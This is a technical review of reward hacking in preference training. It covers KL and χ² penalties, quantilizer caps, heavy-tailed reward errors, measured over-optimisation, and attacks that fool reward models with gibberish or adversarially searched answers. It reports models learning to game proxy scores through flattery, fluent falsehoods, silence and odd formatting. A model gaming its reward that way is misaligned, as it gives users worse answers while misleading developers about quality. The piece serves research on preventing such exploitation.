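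Carey's forum post *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains why one might expect the reference distribution to be safe enough. People who specify a goal may forget some failures, but they should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Flattery is a hard case for this reasoning because a reference model trained on human writing may already flatter often. The same human habit can corrupt both the score and the distribution meant to protect against flaws in the score.

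A cap must also apply to everything the harm depends on, taken together. If each token can become at most twice as likely, a particular 20-token answer can still become about a million times as likely. Similarly, a tenfold cap on each of three messages allows a thousandfold increase for a particular sequence of three. Repeated decisions are among the weaknesses that MIRI lists.

A limit on KL divergence is weaker than a cap on the log-ratio between the two models, because it restricts only the average log-ratio. Suppose the reference model gives some piece of dangerous advice in one answer per million. A model that gives it in a tenth of its answers, and otherwise behaves as before, diverges from the reference by only 1.06 nats. A KL limit of that size therefore allows the advice 100,000 times in a million answers, whereas a cap of 1.06 nats on every log-ratio would allow it about three times.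 Under a KL penalty with β = 0.5, the optimiser would make the advice this frequent only if it scored about 5.8 points above other answers. Mathematical results on heavy-tailed error concern scores where overestimates that large are not vanishingly rare.

A perplexity limit doesn't cap the ratio. The invented model that answers every prompt with one bland 20-token sentence passes the filter, although it has made that sentence about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as likely. Similarly, Carey points out that methods that choose the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and resemblance to the demonstrations have no limit on their possible losses when the range of actions is continuous. So the quantilizer guarantee covers best-of-n sampling but not perplexity limits or fluency scores, for which the shrinkage claim has to rely on the support argument.

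### How both claims can be true

In the earlier example, reviewers caught 40% of fluent exploits and missed about 7 of the 100 exploits in 1,000 unconstrained outputs. Suppose the developer switches to best-of-10 sampling from a reference model that writes no gibberish but writes a fluent, high-scoring, bad answer twice in 1,000 outputs. Under the ceiling, sampling can raise that rate at most tenfold, to 20 in 1,000, and reviewers would miss 12 of those 20. This result is consistent with both the shrinkage and displacement claims, because total exploitation falls by at least four-fifths, but every remaining exploit is fluent and more may get past the reviewers than before, up to 12 compared with about 7.

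If the reference model writes such an answer only once in 1,000 outputs, the ceiling is 10 and reviewers miss at most 6, fewer than they did before. The exploits are still all fluent, but the developer is better off with the constraint, even by the measure most favourable to the displacement claim. Halving this one rate reversed the conclusion, and a better catch rate or fewer draws would do the same, so the dispute is over the size of these quantities.

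## What a KL penalty can guarantee when the score is wrong

Mathematics can settle part of the dispute over how many fluent exploits a constraint leaves behind. For the KL penalty, researchers have worked out what an ideal optimiser would do with a flawed score, and what conditions the flaws must meet for the penalty to protect the true value.

### Why the penalty can't tell true from false

Take a model that already maximises the average proxy score minus β times the KL divergence. Moving a little probability onto an output y gains r(y) per unit moved and costs β · (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1). If the balance of gain and cost were better for one output than for another, shifting probability between them would still pay. So at the maximum the balance is the same for every output:

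r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = constant.

Solving for π gives the formula used in the last two sections,

p*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes the constant Z:

p*(a)/p*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) states this ratio as its Proposition 1. The paper studies image generators, but the algebra holds for any output. As with the two equally likely answers earlier, the ratio between equally natural outputs depends only on their proxy scores, so the penalty cannot favour a true, fluent answer over an equally common false one that scores higher.

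The same ratio also keeps good outputs rare if the reference model rarely produces them, even when they score as well as common ones. He and colleagues therefore apply the penalty only to about 10% of the images in each batch, those that the proxy score ranks far higher than two other reward models do. This comparison checks the score itself, so applied to text it could catch a fluent exploit, but only one that the other models don't also overrate.

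Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also change the score instead of penalising distance from a reference model. They give a bonus to high-scoring answers that the model seldom writes, in case the answers it now writes most often are overrated. They object that limits around a reference model "hide the deeper question of what objective should be optimized".

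### Four possible answers

An invented example shows how the formula treats different kinds of exploit. Suppose a model can answer a question in only four ways:

| Answer | Probability under the reference model | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| Weak | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Fluent but false | 0.05 | 2 | −1 |
| Gibberish | 10⁻⁹ | 10 | −1 |

The score overrates both bad answers, and it overrates gibberish far more. Multiplying each probability by exp(score/β) and rescaling gives the optimal model for each β:

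| | Good | Weak | Fluent but false | Gibberish | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 25% | 5% | about 0 | 0.65 |
| β = 3 | 74% | 19% | 7% | about 0 | 0.66 |
| β = 1 | 75% | 10% | 15% | about 0 | 0.61 |
| β = 0.5 | 60% | 3% | 32% | 6% | 0.23 |
| β = 0.25 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 100% | −1.00 |
| β = 0.25, gibberish filtered out | 20% | 0.1% | 79% | 0 | −0.59 |

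With a strong penalty, the mean value rises slightly above the reference model's, peaking near β = 3. As the penalty weakens further, the model gives the good answer a little more often, but the false answer's frequency increases faster. At β = 1 the mean value is already below the reference model's, and every answer a developer is likely to see is still in good English.

The share of gibberish jumps from 6% to 82% as β falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Under the displacement claim, gibberish serves as a warning, but here the warning comes late, because almost a third of the answers are already fluent falsehoods when the gibberish becomes noticeable. That timing depends on the numbers in the example. If the reference model wrote the gibberish once in a million answers instead of once in a billion, it would already make up almost all the output at β = 0.5.

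Filtering out the gibberish at β = 0.25 supports both sides. Exploits fall from practically all answers to 79%, and the mean value rises from −1 to about −0.59, as the shrinkage claim predicts. But all the remaining exploits are the fluent falsehood, which appeared in fewer than one answer in a million before the filter. The developer would still have done better to keep the reference model unchanged.

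The result is the same whether the filter acts during training or afterwards, although a filter applied only to finished answers would have to discard more than a million for each one it kept. The filtered model is also close to the reference model, with a divergence of 1.9 nats. A model that writes only gibberish has a divergence of 20.7 nats, and Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats when they trained a model to write happy passages.

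### Errors with heavy tails

In the example, one extreme error caused most of the damage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) ask how common extreme errors can be before a KL penalty stops working. They write the proxy score as the true value plus an error, and their answer depends on the tail of the error's distribution under the reference model, which describes how quickly larger errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

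Their central theorem is that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any average score and any KL limit above zero, some model reaches that score within that limit. The proof constructs such a model by raising the total probability of outputs scoring above a threshold t to c/t, for a chosen constant c. Those outputs then add at least about c to the average score. The resulting KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log(1/p), where p is their original total probability. With a heavy tail, this divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

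Suppose one score has a heavy tail, exceeding x with probability 1/x³, and another has a light tail, exceeding x with probability e^(−x). A model can raise its average on either score by 10 or more if 1% of its answers score above 1,000. With the heavy tail, this requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original model. Scoring above a million in one answer per 100,000 has the same effect on the average and requires only 0.0003 nats. With the light tail, both strategies require about 10 nats, and no strategy that raises the average by 10 requires less than 7.6.

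Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for light tails, where a limit on the divergence also limits the average. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a light one, a model can raise its proxy score without limit at almost no divergence, but its average true value cannot rise noticeably above the reference model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieved nothing. If harms also have a light tail, then by the same theorem the average value cannot fall far when the divergence is tiny, so a very tight limit still protects against harm, even though it makes the optimisation useless.

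These theorems show that such models exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing under an ordinary penalty. They expect more trouble when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, because the optimiser can then make the exploits more extreme at the expense of ordinary quality.

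They created the effect artificially by training a small language model, Pythia 1B, with a divergence target of 0.5. They used an existing reward model as a stand-in for the true value, and made the proxy score by adding a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than usual. Later, its answers consisted largely of "the", and the proxy score passed a billion. They note that clipping the score, or capping it at a maximum, would have prevented this.

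However, clipping doesn't prevent fluent exploits. In the four-answer example, clipping every score at 2 gives gibberish the same score as the fluent falsehood, but gibberish has a far lower starting probability. At β = 0.25, the optimal model then gives the fluent falsehood in 79% of its answers, the same share as with the gibberish filter.

### What light tails do and don't promise

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. They prove similar results, again assuming independence, for an optimiser that accepts any output scoring above a threshold. Raising the threshold raises the average true value indefinitely when errors are light-tailed, but when errors are heavy-tailed, the average eventually falls back to that of the reference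 model.

Independence means that the score is as likely to overrate a good answer as a bad one, so a high score is evidence of quality. If value and error both follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, on average four fifths of any extra score is extra value. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n sampling with those spreads. When the error followed a bell curve, the value of the chosen output rose steadily up to 65,536 draws. In most runs with a heavy-tailed error, it began to fall after 100 to 1,000 draws.

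Fluent exploits are hard to reconcile with the assumption that a score's errors are independent of an answer's quality. If a reward model overrates flattery, its errors are concentrated on answers that are worse because they flatter. The four-answer example also breaks the assumption, because the score is exactly right for the good and weak answers and too high only for the bad ones. Its errors are finite, so they have no heavy tail, but the optimal model still goes badly wrong. The theorem that a heavy-tailed score can rise without limit with almost no divergence does not assume independence, so this negative result is more general than the positive one.

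Weaker assumptions that sound sufficient can fail. Kwa and colleagues describe a score that is right on average at every level of true value and has only light-tailed errors. The value follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Answers whose value lies between −1 and 1 get random errors with standard deviation 2, and all others get no error. At a threshold of 6, about one answer in 800 passes because of a lucky error, while one in a billion passes on merit. Kwa and colleagues say the average value of the answers that pass tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit works out to 1 instead, because an error is most likely to lift an answer over the threshold when its value is already near 1. Either way, the answers that pass are mediocre on average, however high the threshold.

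Kwa and colleagues examined whether two open reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. They then compared the score distributions with known light-tailed and heavy-tailed ones. The scores looked roughly bell-shaped, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

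Random sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also searched directly for high-scoring strings with a method designed to attack language models. The best string they found scored only about 2.6 points above the average, and its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. Using it in 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. A developer could gain much more at the same divergence by selecting high-scoring ordinary answers.

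For these two models, a KL penalty looks like good protection against rare strings with enormous scores. But 16,000 samples are too few to rule out something that happens once in a million texts, and the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. The measurements also cover the total score, not its error. A score that looks light-tailed can still be consistently a point or two higher for flattering answers than for honest ones, and the fluent falsehood in the four-answer example needed no more than that.

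Kwa and colleagues suspect such a dependence because Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had found that heavy optimisation lowers true quality, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL penalties alone cannot explain why training on human preferences has worked as well as it has. Theorists have not resolved the problem since. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for KL-penalised learning when the learner's model of the reward is imperfect, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

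### When the reference model is only an imitation of people

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) question the assumption made so far that the reference model's probabilities are a sound guide to what is normal. A developer would like to keep the optimised model close to how people behave who can be trusted to avoid certain bad outcomes, but can only keep it close to a model that has learned to imitate those people.

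KL divergence is not symmetric. Training an imitator reduces the divergence of people from the imitator, which penalises it heavily for ruling out something people do but only lightly for allowing something they never do. Suppose the imitator matches people except that it gives a 1% chance to an action they never take. The divergence of people from the imitator is then only 0.01 nats. An optimised model that matches the imitator exactly incurs no KL penalty, but its divergence from people is infinite.

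A careful imitator has good reason to leave such room. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator, which assigns a weight to every computer program that might be producing the behaviour it observes. Shorter programs start with more weight, which halves for each extra bit of length. As data arrives, the imitator drops programs that predicted badly.

Any program that predicts the trusted people well has a variant that behaves identically until some particular event occurs and then maximises the proxy score. If the event has never happened, both programs fit the data equally well. The variant's only disadvantage is its extra length, the bits needed to describe the event, the score and the switch. So the imitator must always give some weight to the possibility that people will start maximising the score once the event occurs.

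An optimiser can exploit this by waiting for the event and then behaving like the variant. If the switch takes 40 extra bits to describe, the imitator gives the variants at least 2⁻⁴⁰ of the weight it gives the originals, so the switch adds at most about 28 nats to the optimiser's KL divergence from the imitator. This total doesn't grow, however long the optimiser then goes on maximising the score. To rule out such behaviour, the KL limit must be smaller than this total and must apply to the model's whole lifetime. A limit per token doesn't help, since even a small amount per token soon adds up to 28 nats.

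The safe KL limit rises extremely slowly with the amount of training data. As data accumulates, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, so the shortest description of one gets longer and the switch requires more KL divergence. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

No real language model is an ideal imitator of this kind, so the researchers tested the idea on the base version of Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a 256-token conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward was a sentiment classifier's positivity score for each of the student's replies. Mixtral also served as the reference model. The researchers set a hard limit on KL for the whole conversation, of either 10 or 20 nats, instead of using a penalty.

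With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5 on its scale from 0 to 1. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used much of its budget in the first few turns, after which Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little to the KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time. As judge, GPT-3.5 preferred the unoptimised teacher in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat teacher and 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat teacher.

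A behaviour reachable with a KL budget of 10 nats should have a probability of at least about one in 22,000 under the reference model. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers students with silence. They infer that the optimised teacher was further from people than from Mixtral, as their argument predicts. Lengthening the conversations without raising the budget did not make empty responses rarer, and with a budget of 20 nats it made them more frequent.

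The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. The theorem concerns strategies that are simple because they can be described as "maximise the score", and silence was simple for a different reason. Silence also isn't a fluent exploit in the usual sense, since it would pass a perplexity limit once established but anyone who read a transcript would notice it. Still, "agree with whatever the user believes" is also a simple pattern. If an optimiser can switch a model into silence with 10 to 20 nats of KL divergence, it can presumably switch it into steady agreement with less, because language models already agree with users fairly often.

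Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model. It would use several plausible accounts of how the trusted people behave and give each action the lowest probability that any account assigns. The remaining probability would go to requesting a person's help. If one of these accounts is correct, a system that stays close to this model is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the trusted people. Nobody yet knows a practical way to build such a model. It would also exclude only what the trusted people would never do, so it would still allow flattery or plausible mistakes if those people produce them.

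### A penalty that grows faster than KL

The KL penalty on an output rises with the logarithm of how much more likely the output has become. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which uses the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = average of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1) over texts that π writes.

Three exploits from earlier sections show how much this changes:

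| Change from the reference model | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees with a mistaken user, up from 20% of answers | 1.6 | 4 |
| Gives a piece of dangerous advice in 10% of answers, up from one in a million | 1.06 | about 10,000 |
| Always prints one fixed 20-token string of gibberish | 150 | about 10⁶⁵ |

The dangerous advice incurs a smaller KL penalty than the flattery but a χ² penalty 2,500 times as large. The χ² penalty is therefore far better at stopping a model from making rare outputs common, but it does comparatively little to discourage exploits that are already common.

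Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee from it. They assume that the proxy score and the true value have a positive correlation ρ across the reference model's own outputs. If σ_V and σ_r are the standard deviations of the value and the score across those outputs, then

(gain in value)/σ_V ≥ (1/ρ) · [(gain in score)/σ_r − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

To see why, we can measure both quantities in standard deviations and subtract ρ times the value from the score. The remainder is the misleading part of the score, and its variance across the reference model's outputs is 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the distribution can shift a quantity's average by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The misleading part can therefore add at most √(1 − ρ²) · √χ² to the average score, and any gain beyond that must come from the true value.

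The bound holds even if the errors are heavy-tailed or depend on the true value, as long as the variances are finite. It does require that the optimised model write nothing that the reference model could never write. The recommended objective under the theory is the average score minus λ · √χ², with λ = σ_r · √(1 − ρ²), so a developer has to know ρ to set the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better model exists but the bound never rises above zero. Even then, maximising the bound keeps the true value from falling below the reference model's.

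They tested the idea by training a chatbot with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true value. The chatbot scored 16.37 on the larger model before optimisation and 9.16 after training without a penalty. It scored 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best χ² penalty, where each figure is the median of five runs. Both penalties clearly prevented the collapse. The difference between their scores is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, 0.27, so it is weak evidence that χ² is better. An exploit that fools both reward models would also count as an improvement in this test.

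Improvement is easier to guarantee for chatbots that write a single reply than for agents that take many steps. For these agents, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising changes in the choice of action at each step cannot guarantee an improvement, whichever divergence the developer picks from a broad family. A small change at one step can lead to situations the reference model would almost never encounter, so the penalty has to cover the situations the agent reaches as well as its choices in them.

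The Rényi divergences are a family indexed by an order α. KL divergence is the limit as α approaches 1, and order 2 is log(1 + χ²). At infinite order, the divergence depends only on the largest probability ratio, which a quantilizer caps. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that limits of order above 1 bound the growth of the proxy score for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, where a KL limit can fail. In the paper's experiments, higher orders also kept the proxy score closer to a gold reward model than KL did. This fixes the failure that Kwa and colleagues identified, but a common, fluent answer can have an inflated score even without heavy tails.

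The χ² guarantee can be checked in the four-answer example, where the correlation between score and value is only 0.27, which makes λ about 0.49. The optimal model gives the good answer 87% of the time, the fluent falsehood 13%, the weak answer never, and gibberish about 13 times in a billion. Its mean value is 0.74, above the guaranteed 0.70 and the 0.66 that the best KL penalty achieves. The method improves the average here, but it also more than doubles the share of fluent falsehoods, from 5% to 13%.

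The result also depends on measuring the correlation correctly. A developer would have to estimate it by asking people to rate ordinary outputs of the reference model. Suppose the raters can't see that the fluent answer is false and give it a 1, the same rating as the good answer. The measured correlation then rises to 0.91, and λ falls to 0.22. With that penalty, the optimal model almost every time gives the false answer, which has a true value of −1 but would still get a 1 from the same raters.

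## How much exploitation remains in measured training runs

The formulas show which errors a KL penalty can't correct, but not how much those errors matter in real reward models. To measure that, most experiments use a stronger model's scores as the true value.

### Gold scores rise and then fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established the method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used the labels to train and test proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

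The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score R closely followed

best-of-n sampling: R = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The constant a reflects how much the model gains early on, and b reflects how quickly over-optimisation cancels the gain. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results from up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

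The formulas also show how far a developer can optimize past the peak before losing all the gain in gold score. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. Under reinforcement learning, it is e², or about 7.4, times as large.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The researchers compared only these two sizes and warn that models able to manipulate a score deliberately might not follow this pattern.

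The rise and fall also appears without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The weight β limits divergence from a reference model, much as it does in a KL penalty. They tested seven values of β on three model sizes and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones. The summaries generally improved and then got worse as the permitted divergence grew. The runs with the loosest limits usually peaked after a quarter of the training data.

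Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n sampling chose with a 12-million-parameter proxy for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer selected from 10 samples was "A sponge", which is correct. The answer selected from 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. It had a higher proxy score than the sponge answer (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). The tornado answer is a fluent exploit because it is written in ordinary English and scores well on the proxy but is useless.

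The best of 30,000 answers described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, so the gold model also scored a wrong answer above the sponge. Single questions are much noisier than the averages, but the example shows that both models can overrate the same wrong answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out cases where human labellers choose answers that only appear to be what they wanted. Those exploits matter most to the displacement claim.

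### What the KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. In a separate test, they varied the penalty while keeping the language model and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. A penalised run settled at some KL divergence with about the same gold score that an unpenalised run had when it passed that point, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

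At any given KL divergence, the proxy score was higher with the penalty than without it, so the gap between proxy and gold scores was wider. The extra proxy score is exploitation by definition, because the true value did not rise with it. The theory suggests this happens because an unpenalised model drifts partly in directions unrelated to the score, whereas a penalty discourages any movement that the score doesn't reward.

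Adding a penalty can still help a developer. Without one, a run that nobody stops keeps losing gold score, and a strong enough penalty prevents that. But a developer who can already tell when to stop gains nothing from the penalty in this set-up, and one who watches the proxy score will be more misled with the penalty than without it.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training. They mostly used default settings, and PPO, their training algorithm, already limits how far the model can move from its own recent versions. They observed that this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they did not know why.

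They also point out that KL divergence is a poor measure of how much optimisation has taken place. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. A model can diverge a long way without either score changing, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially with little KL divergence.

The experiment doesn't support either claim about the kind of exploit that remains, because Gao and colleagues compared scores and did not examine whether the penalised model's exploits were subtler than the unpenalised model's. A wider gap could arise because a model found more exploits, found worse ones or used the same ones more often.

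In later experiments, the penalty also mostly had a limited effect. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found similar reward hacking at every KL weight and describes this result as consistent with that of Gao and colleagues. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train models in simulated rule systems with loopholes. Adding a KL term to keep the models close to their starting point only marginally changed their search for loopholes.

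### Searching outside natural language

According to the shrinkage claim, much of what an optimiser could exploit lies outside ordinary language. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched that region in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. Reinforcement learning on a language model normally starts from readable text, so they used a fixed rule to replace every token in the attacking model's answer with a different one, and the reward model scored the resulting gibberish. The attacker learns which of its own tokens lead to high scores after scrambling. It needs no access to the reward model's internals, and the researchers switched off the KL penalty.

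They used two scrambling rules. One applies a single fixed shuffle to the vocabulary. The other takes one model's token numbers and looks them up in a different model's vocabulary. They attacked two Skywork reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama version ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. For comparison, they also scored GPT-5's answers and strings of random tokens.

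| Text | Mean score, Llama reward model | Mean score, Qwen reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Gibberish, other model's vocabulary | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 14.81 |

On the Llama reward model, 97.6% of the attacks that used another model's vocabulary scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, as did all 800 attacks that used the shuffled vocabulary. When the prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, one attack repeated programming terms such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, and GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

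The low scores for random tokens complicate the support argument, that a reward model errs most on text unlike its training data. These reward models correctly gave low scores to almost all gibberish. Before training, the attacker's shuffled text averaged −18.15 on the Llama model, and about 1% of it outscored GPT-5. Exploitable strings are rare, but reinforcement learning found them reliably. Kwa and colleagues had earlier searched two older reward models and found no string that scored far above average, so failing to find such strings is weak evidence that a reward model has none.

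Even a small KL penalty should keep a chatbot from writing these strings, which were up to 2,048 tokens long. Suppose a string of that length averaged only 1 nat of surprisal per token under the reference model. Always writing that string would add about 2,000 nats of KL divergence and gain some 26 points over the GPT-5 answers, so the gain would outweigh the penalty only if β were below about 0.013. Real gibberish would probably have higher surprisal, so β would have to be even smaller.

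However, the 26 points don't measure how much exploitation a naturalness constraint removes. GPT-5 wasn't trying to please this reward model when it wrote its answers, so an optimiser confined to readable text would presumably have scored higher. Zhang and colleagues did not run the same attacker on readable text, so it is unknown whether the best readable exploits would score 20 or 40.

### Attacks that stay closer to readable text

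Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, attacked reward models without scrambling. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, the target r₁ and a second model r₂. It trains a language model to maximise

r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y),

as long as the target scores the answer y above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt x. The weight λ is large, so the attacker looks for answers that the target likes and the second model strongly dislikes.

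Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the target scored its answer above another answer but a judge preferred the other one. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced each answer. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, judged answers to 128 prompts, and their preference counted only if it stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. The last column of the table shows a model that they trained against a reward model in the ordinary way, but for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

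| Target reward model | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Ordinary overtraining, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The difference between Adv-RM and ordinary overtraining bears on the second of the four questions at the start, whether a constraint reduces the exploits that exist or only those an optimiser finds. All three reward models have errors that a targeted search can find on most prompts, but ordinary training found far fewer of them, even when it went on too long. For every test prompt in a smaller experiment with a gold reward model, Adv-RM produced an answer that the proxy rated above average and the gold model rated extremely low. Ordinary overtraining did so for 1.3% of prompts. Bukharin and colleagues found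 that the overtrained model often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

The Adv-RM attacks are readable only in a loose sense. Against the Skywork model, repeating the prompt could score well. Against Llama-Nemotron, the attacker put gibberish in the middle of long passages, and against Nemotron 340B it left out punctuation. A reader would notice any of these, and the attacker's objective contained no term for naturalness. Llama 405B agreed with human judges on only some of the attacks. It confirmed 24% of those on Llama-Nemotron, while the human judges confirmed 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the same examples may fool AI judges.

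One of their side results is more worrying for automatic detection of fluent exploits. Developers sometimes train two reward models on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a sign that a score is unreliable. Disagreement was a useful warning for answers from the attacking model, where its correlation with the gold score was −0.70, but the correlation was only −0.05 for ordinary answers. This check therefore works best on the strange text that a naturalness constraint already excludes, and is almost no help in judging the quality of the text that remains.

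To repair the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 successful attacks to its training data, each labelled as worse than an ordinary answer, and retrained it from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking set in, although their best performance rose only slightly. The process took about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

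The failure of one attack does not prove that the exploits are gone. Adv-RM can't find errors that both of its reward models share, so it would miss a widely shared bias towards confident or flattering answers. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, retraining on discovered exploits didn't prevent reward hacking at all. The tasks were clinical counselling and creative writing, where exploits may have been closer to good answers than missing punctuation is, but no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of exploit.

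### A KL penalty against an alternative

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty that doesn't measure closeness to a reference model. They reason that two answers with nearly the same meaning should have nearly the same true value, so if their proxy scores are far apart, at least one score must be wrong. They conclude that a model whose high score depends on a narrow peak is probably exploiting an error, and that training should favour broad plateaus.

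Their method, gradient regularisation, maximises

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average proxy score, ∇J is its rate of change as the model's weights change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. They compared this with a KL penalty and with no penalty on two kinds of task. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the score came from a reward model and the table gives the share of comparisons won against reference answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it gives the share of correct answers, and the score came from either a program that checked the answer or a small AI judge that was shown the correct answer.

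| Task and source of score | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
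| GSM8K, AI judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, AI judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Of these experiments, the one in the last row gives the clearest evidence for the shrinkage claim. When trained against the AI judge without a penalty, the model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems, but it improved by 18 points when trained with a KL penalty. The exploits were also visible in the unpenalised runs, where the smaller model learned to write excess brackets and made-up HTML tags that raised its grade.

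The KL penalty did not bring the model up to the 72.4% it reached when a program did the checking. Exploits that survived the penalty could explain part of the difference, but so could noisier grades from the judge. Ackermann and colleagues did not sort the remaining wrong answers by cause.

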